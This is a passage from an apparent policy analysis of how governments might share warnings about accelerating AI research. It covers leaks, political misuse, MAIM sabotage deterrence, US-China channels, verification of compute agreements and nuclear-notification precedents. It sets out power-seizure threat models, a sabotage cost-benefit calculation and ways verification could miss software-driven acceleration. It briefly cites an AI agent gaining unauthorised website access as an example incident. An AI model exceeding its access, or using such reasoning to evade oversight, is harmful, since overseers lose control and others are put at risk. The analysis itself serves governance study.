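Government agencies might fail to keep the companies' secrets. In November 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter) reported a breach of one of the military's biggest cloud systems and at least six other recent cyber incidents in the federal government. One of those incidents affected the CIA and Clayton's own office, and came to light as Clayton was becoming acting cyber director (Stanciuc, 2026, *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*). It exposed some unclassified information from a network for analysing public material, but a person familiar with the incident said no classified information was involved (IBTimes UK, *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*).

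Officials could keep the most sensitive reports on classified systems, which are probably harder to break into. But state officials and most university researchers couldn't read them, and errors in the figures would be more likely to go unnoticed.

Officials may also want the acceleration to continue. President Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force the task of keeping America ahead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high," AFP reported. If he learned that an American company was pulling away from its Chinese rivals, he might want to protect its success instead of investigating the danger. CAISI should therefore make its technical assessment before anyone decides whether the news is good for the country, and record it where later officials can find it.

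A government could also use the information to help one company or harm another. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry, advises the president on AI. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After such a dispute, a company has good reason to worry about how officials would use a report that its research was accelerating. The Institute for Progress includes avoiding misuse among its five tests for any new policy.

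The most serious possibility is that a government would take the capability for itself. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that automating government work could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. The memorandum that offers companies protection also instructs the military, in The Next Web's summary, to "never let a vendor pull the plug", so the government would receive warnings about systems it also wanted to use.

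Keeping officials ignorant would not remove these dangers, because a company could misuse the same capability without their knowledge. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing key information about the government's AI systems, requiring those systems to obey the law, and giving citizens' groups AI tools to detect abuse. These safeguards would take years to establish, so governments would have to start before a warning arrived.

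Sending the same monthly figures to both CAISI and a congressional committee would make it harder for the White House to suppress a warning, but it would add another place from which the figures could leak. Publishing the thresholds in advance would also help, because an official who wanted to spare a favoured company or punish a disliked one would have to break a public rule.

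## How could rival governments warn one another?

If US officials learned that an American company's AI research was accelerating, they would have to decide whether to tell the Chinese government. Staying silent might let the United States keep a large technological lead. But Chinese officials might find out anyway, or wrongly suspect an acceleration, and try to stop it. Existing channels between governments deal mostly with incidents, and none carries regular figures on how fast AI research is progressing.

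### Why an honest warning could backfire

Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of one country gaining a decisive military lead could prompt its rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. Suppose a rival government puts the harm of being left behind at 100, and the downside of sabotaging the other country's AI project, including any retaliation, at 20. If sabotage works half the time, it is worth trying once the rival thinks an acceleration is more than 40 per cent likely (0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20). A rival that put the chance at 20 per cent would hold back, but an honest warning would raise its estimate to nearly 100 per cent and make sabotage worthwhile.

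The government giving the warning would therefore have to offer something with it, such as limits on military use or access for inspectors. If the offer cut the rival's expected harm from 100 to 30, the rival would lose more from sabotage than it gained, even if it was certain about the acceleration. Without such an offer, and with these invented numbers, a rival that wrongly put the chance of acceleration at 50 per cent would sabotage a project that was not accelerating. A way to prove that nothing unusual is happening could therefore be as valuable as a way to send a warning.

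### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that the threat of sabotage could itself keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call this kind of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because they expect retaliation.

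Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate its rivals through AI should expect them to disable its project before it succeeds. The rivals might start by spying and covertly interfering with training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position. They want to make the standoff more stable, for instance by building data centres away from cities and developing inspections that don't expose secrets.

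The argument holds only if a rival would notice the attempt in time to stop it, and the state making the attempt expects this. Rivals also have to be able to see restraint, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may overestimate or underestimate each other's progress. A local, software-driven explosion would be especially hard to judge. Outsiders relying on released models might not confirm that progress had doubled in speed until it was ten times as fast. A company that kept accelerating would leave clearer evidence, and spies could detect the acceleration much sooner. But a spy with enough access to measure it could probably also steal the methods behind it. The rival could then accelerate too, and the explosion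 would no longer be local.

MAIM is also less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Sabotage under MAIM has to come before the danger is certain, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss. Even with Anthropic's records, METR could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up, and a foreign intelligence service would probably have to decide on worse evidence.

Sabotage might not achieve much either. A training run that takes months on one large cluster is a fairly good target, but a company improving its software may be running thousands of small experiments in several places. A cyberattack might delay the company for a few weeks while it restored its backups and strengthened its defences. Bombing the data centres would delay it for longer but could start a war.

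Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also write mainly about states, but a government may not know what a company on its own territory is doing. When METR published its conclusion about Anthropic in November 2026, Chinese officials could read it on the same day as most American officials. A rival might not believe that a government didn't know about an acceleration in its own country. MAIM explains why governments will spy on AI companies more convincingly than it explains why they would stay calm about what they find.

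### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). It also announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits". The Express Tribune reported that China's statement called this dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". President Xi Jinping said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

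A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the notification mechanism would be for national security incidents, as The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reports. But the White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to share.

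Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave examples of incidents the two governments would be likely to report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included unexpected behaviour during AI research as well as deliberate attacks. A government could perhaps report a sudden acceleration in AI research as unexpected behaviour, but an acceleration that a company had planned would not fit any of these examples.

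Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Neither government can warn the other until it receives these reports. In the Medicare case, for example, a hotline between governments would not have made OpenAI report any sooner.

On 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could eventually help them compare progress, since governments that use the same tests can understand each other's results. But sharing test methods doesn't reveal how the models scored, and testing before release could miss a model that speeds up a company's research, because the company might never release it.

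Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks when he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would take place.

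Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That might make a rival's accelerating AI progress less frightening, but it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

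Statements from both governments give reason to doubt that they would report an acceleration or believe a warning about one. Trump has said that "Whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). A leader who believes this has little reason to tell his main competitor that he is winning. China's foreign ministry has dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fear-mongering", so Beijing might suspect that an American warning was an attempt to slow China down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support, though he thought talking could still help both governments understand the risks.

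### What other governments have agreed

On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers representing 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They called on companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

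That institution could come closest to providing a warning if its thresholds covered the pace of progress as well as what models can do. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement isn't binding, creates no institution and specifies no thresholds. The United States and China, the governments most likely to have an acceleration to report, were not among the first signatories.

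The international network of AI safety institutes includes the United States. It grew out of a declaration in Seoul in May 2024 and started work that November with ten members, including Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The Seoul text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists sharing information about models' "capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate" and monitoring safety incidents. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

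The network has mostly developed shared testing methods. Its first joint exercise used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. Its members could agree on how to calculate an acceleration factor, so that one country would understand another's warning. But an institute that can't demand a company's records may have none to share, and the phrase "as appropriate" allows it to withhold any it does have.

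| Channel | Information on incidents | Information on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| **US-China incident channel** | Yes, but neither side has published a definition | None announced |
| **US-China dialogue** | Discussion of risks | None announced; testing practices may help comparisons |
| **Heads-of-state statement** | Calls for shared reports | None; proposes meetings when models reach capability thresholds |
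| **Institutes' network** | Monitoring is among its founding aims | None as a routine; members may share what models can do |

### What could a rival check for itself?

Two reports from July 2025 examine how states could verify an AI agreement without trusting each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, covers rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, covers how states could check each of several possible agreements.

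Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and electricity use gives a rough idea of how busy the chips are. Inspectors could compare a company's declared training runs with the amount of computation its chips could have done.

Suppose a company declares that it used 100,000 chips for 180 days on one training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would take about 145 days. The inspectors would ask what the chips did for the other 35 days. They could also check the declared run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on computers that both sides trusted.

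This accounting would miss a software-driven acceleration. If the company found a way to train models three times as efficiently, its next run could use the same chips, electricity and number of operations. The inspectors' figures would match, but the new model would be as good as one that used to need three times the computing power.

A limit on automated research would be hard to check for a similar reason. AI agents redesigning a company's training code and AI agents helping its customers may run the same model on the same kind of chip. A monitoring device might show whether the output left the building, but a company could send its research through an outside address. Measuring total chip use would not help much either, because a company can move chips from one project to another, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra.

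Interviews and whistleblowers would be more useful here, because staff know whether their research has sped up. But an American company would not want Chinese inspectors questioning its researchers, who might reveal how they had sped it up. A team that both governments accepted could examine the records and tell each side only how many times faster the research had become. The team would need the same kind of access in both countries that METR has at Anthropic, and neither government has offered that.

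Export controls could also deter Chinese companies from declaring all the chips they use, because they might be admitting that some had reached them illegally. An agreement on declarations would therefore have to settle what happens to those chips. But American officials said in September that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

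Some of the monitoring technology also doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called for more investment in monitoring technology so that China and the United States could make a deal later. That investment would help more with enforcing limits on large training runs than with detecting a software-driven acceleration.

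### What Chernobyl changed

Governments have solved a similar problem before. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing until 28 April, when it made a short announcement after a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. By the end of September, states had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the Soviet Union had signed it.

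The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happened must immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It must give the time, exact place and nature of the accident. It must then provide other information as it becomes available, including the probable cause, the amount released, the weather and any protective measures. Each member must also name a contact point for these messages.

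An agreement on AI could copy much of this. It could set in advance the acceleration factor that triggers a message, the office that receives it and what it contains, such as the margin of error, the share of the acceleration likely due to AI and the steps officials have taken to keep the research under control. Officials would then not have to decide during an emergency how much to tell a rival.

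But the comparison with nuclear accidents fails. Radiation from Chernobyl reached detectors in other countries within two days, so the Soviet Union could not have kept the accident secret for long. An improved algorithm produces no signal that other countries could detect in this way. Unlike an accident, which happens at a particular time and place, an acceleration in AI progress builds up over months, and experts may disagree about when it began.

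A government may deny an accident even when other countries have physical evidence of it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site called Mayak, but Russia denied that an accident there was the source. The levels that reached other countries were too low to be dangerous, so Russia may not have had a duty to notify them.

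States also have less incentive to warn one another of an acceleration in AI progress than of a reactor accident, because a state may gain a great deal from the acceleration and its rival may use the warning to plan sabotage. A state gains nothing from a reactor accident, and its neighbours can use a warning to keep people indoors or hand out iodine tablets.

Missile tests are a closer comparison in that respect, because states want to have missiles. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice reveals little, since the other side's satellites would see the launch anyway, and it makes the other side less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

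Governments could also notify one another of their largest training runs, which rivals can partly detect from the size and power use of data centres. Notice of a run would reduce the risk that a rival mistook a busy data centre for a bid for dominance. However, a software-driven acceleration has no start date to announce, and rivals could not use satellites to detect one that a government failed to report.
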